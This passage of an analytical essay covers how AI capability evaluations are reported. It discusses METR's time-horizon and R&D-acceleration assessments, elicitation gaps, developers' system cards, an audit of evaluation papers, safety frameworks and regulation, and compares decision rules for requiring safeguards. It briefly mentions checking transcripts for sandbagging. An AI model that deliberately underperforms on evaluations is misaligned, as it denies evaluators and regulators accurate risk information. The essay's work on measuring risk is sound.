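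METR's November 2026 update uses longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models' abilities in AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They put their robustness checks in a separate section and include diagnostics for the time horizons in an appendix.

The update also shows why a report should separate results by kind of task. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A reader who saw only the time horizons might expect much better results on work that requires judgement.

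New tasks also change what is being estimated. METR (2026) acknowledged that its January 2026 revision of the task suite did so slightly, and that it needed to define the range of tasks it wanted to measure. Any difference between the 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and one from the later update may therefore be partly due to the tasks rather than the models.

### A statistical interval and a wider judgement

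METR used a better format in November 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It gave two ranges, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

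The interval comes from a calculation, while the wider range also allows for errors the calculation leaves out. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could report the measured score and the reachable rate in the same way.

Readers can't check the wider range, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When evidence has to stay secret, a table like this at least shows readers how much they are taking on trust.

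### What developers and researchers leave out

Recent reports on individual models contain several of the items in the first table. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company handled refusals and gives the number of transcripts it checked for sandbagging. For Zero Energy, AISI reports the number of runs, the configuration error and the lack of defenders. AISI also calls its results a floor, which gives the direction of the remaining error but not its size.

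Critics complained that the conclusions in developers' 2025 system cards often didn't follow from the results. OpenAI's o3, for example, did well on four biology tests, matching or clearly beating human experts on most of them. OpenAI still placed the model below its high-risk threshold, without explaining which results would have put it above.

The critics also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older version, so the evaluators' results for that version differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind raised its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

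The critics picked these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how large the problem usually is. In partial defence of the developers, outsiders can test public models and catch such errors. But they can usually do so only after release, when the developer has already made the decision that the test was meant to inform.

Academic papers often lack even more basic information. *Frontier Lag* examines 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluate language models, mostly in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available give the date of the tests. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was turned on. About half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

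The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind the best public model of the time on an index of AI capabilities. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point gap may be too high, because the audit estimated the test date for most papers. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who give dates may also be more careful in other ways.

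The audit proposes a 13-item checklist covering the model version and the elicitation. It also illustrates how small weaknesses in a setup might compound. If nine choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, about 63% (0.95^9) remains. In practice, a good choice in one area can make up for a poor one in another, so the real loss may be smaller.

### What the rules require

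Developers' safety frameworks describe how they promise to manage serious risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve of them on 65 criteria, borrowed partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an outsider couldn't tell which test result would lead to action.

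These ratings measure what developers promise in writing, not how well they test. A developer with a vague framework may still do careful evaluations, but if it releases a model after a worrying result, nobody outside can show that it broke a promise.

This matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The law doesn't clearly define a violation. A developer that promises "appropriate" elicitation therefore takes less legal risk than one that promises five setups and a second team.

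The EU's Code of Practice partly avoids this problem because it sets its own standards, including the rules on elicitation and safety margins described earlier. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so the AI Office still has to judge whether a developer's choice is reasonable.

Barnett and Thiergart propose a stricter approach. Regulators would require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Independent experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

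### Comparing rules for the decision

A developer needs a rule for acting on a result. A rule that flags more of the dangerous models usually also raises more false alarms, so it makes sense to compare rules on both.

Suppose two models are being considered for release. The dangerous one is the model in the 50-task example, with an average rate of 30% and a reachable rate of 45%. The safer one has an average rate of 25% and a reachable rate of 30%, so it doesn't need the extra safeguards. Every score has a standard error of 5.6 points. Suppose also that a second team would close two thirds of either model's elicitation gap and confirm its score on new tasks.

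| Require safeguards if… | Dangerous model caught | False alarm for the safer model | Shift in the odds if there is no alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the score is at least 40% | 4% | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| the score's 95% upper limit is at least 40% | 44% | 15% | 1.5 |
| the score plus 10 points is at least 40% | 50% | 19% | 1.6 |
| the score plus 15 points is at least 40% | 81% | 50% | 2.7 |
| the second team's score plus 5 points is at least 40% | 81% | 12% | 4.7 |
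| the 95% upper limit, including a gap of 10 ± 8 points, is at least 40% | 99.8% | 98% | 12 |

The upper limits are one-sided. The last column shows how much the absence of an alarm should shift the odds towards "safer". It is the chance of no alarm for the safer model divided by that chance for the dangerous one.

An upper limit on the score that covers only statistical error is a bad safety rule when the elicitation gap is large. It does almost as well as a 10-point margin here only because the test is small. With 500 tasks instead of 50, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points and the upper limit moves closer to the score. The upper-limit rule would then catch the dangerous model less than once in 10,000 evaluations, so a developer could avoid the safeguards just by testing more. The 10-point margin would still catch it half the time, and its false alarms would drop from 19% to 0.2%.

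A fixed margin is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is the same for every model. Raising it from 10 to 15 points catches dangerous models more often but causes many more false alarms. A second team does better because it gathers new information about the model being tested. It catches dangerous models as often as the 15-point margin, with about a quarter of the false alarms.

That result depends on the second team's skill. If the team found no improvement, the same rule would catch the dangerous model only 19% of the time. A second team also costs money, delays the release and needs access to the model.

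In this example, including the gap in the upper limit means requiring safeguards for almost every dangerous model, but also for almost every safer one.

Whether that is too cautious depends on Kaur's loss ratio L (the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from a false alarm). Starting from even odds, the developer should skip the safeguards only if the test shifts the odds by at least a factor of L. A negative result from the second team shifts them by a factor of 4.7, which is enough if L is 4 but far too little if L is 100.

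At L = 100, a developer starting from even odds would need evidence beyond any rule in the table to justify skipping the safeguards. If the model were clearly weaker than one already in safe use, for instance, the odds might start at 25 to 1 in its favour, and the second team's result would raise them to about 120 to 1.

The same test result can therefore justify a minor precaution without justifying a drastic one. Extra monitoring is a small burden, so L is high and a modest chance of danger is enough reason to add it. Stopping development is a much larger burden. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation for models that act on their own, so their rule would stop work on high-risk systems whatever the tests found. That would prevent the release of dangerous systems that tests had wrongly cleared, but it would also delay every system that was safe. The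 case for the rule depends on how likely and severe the danger is, which can't be determined from test scores alone.

Developers can limit the cost of second teams by using them only when the first result leaves real doubt. With a gap of 10 ± 8 points, even the upper limit is under the threshold if the score is below about 14%, so a second team would rarely be worth the delay. A score of 30% would justify one, unless the developer preferred to add the safeguards straight away.
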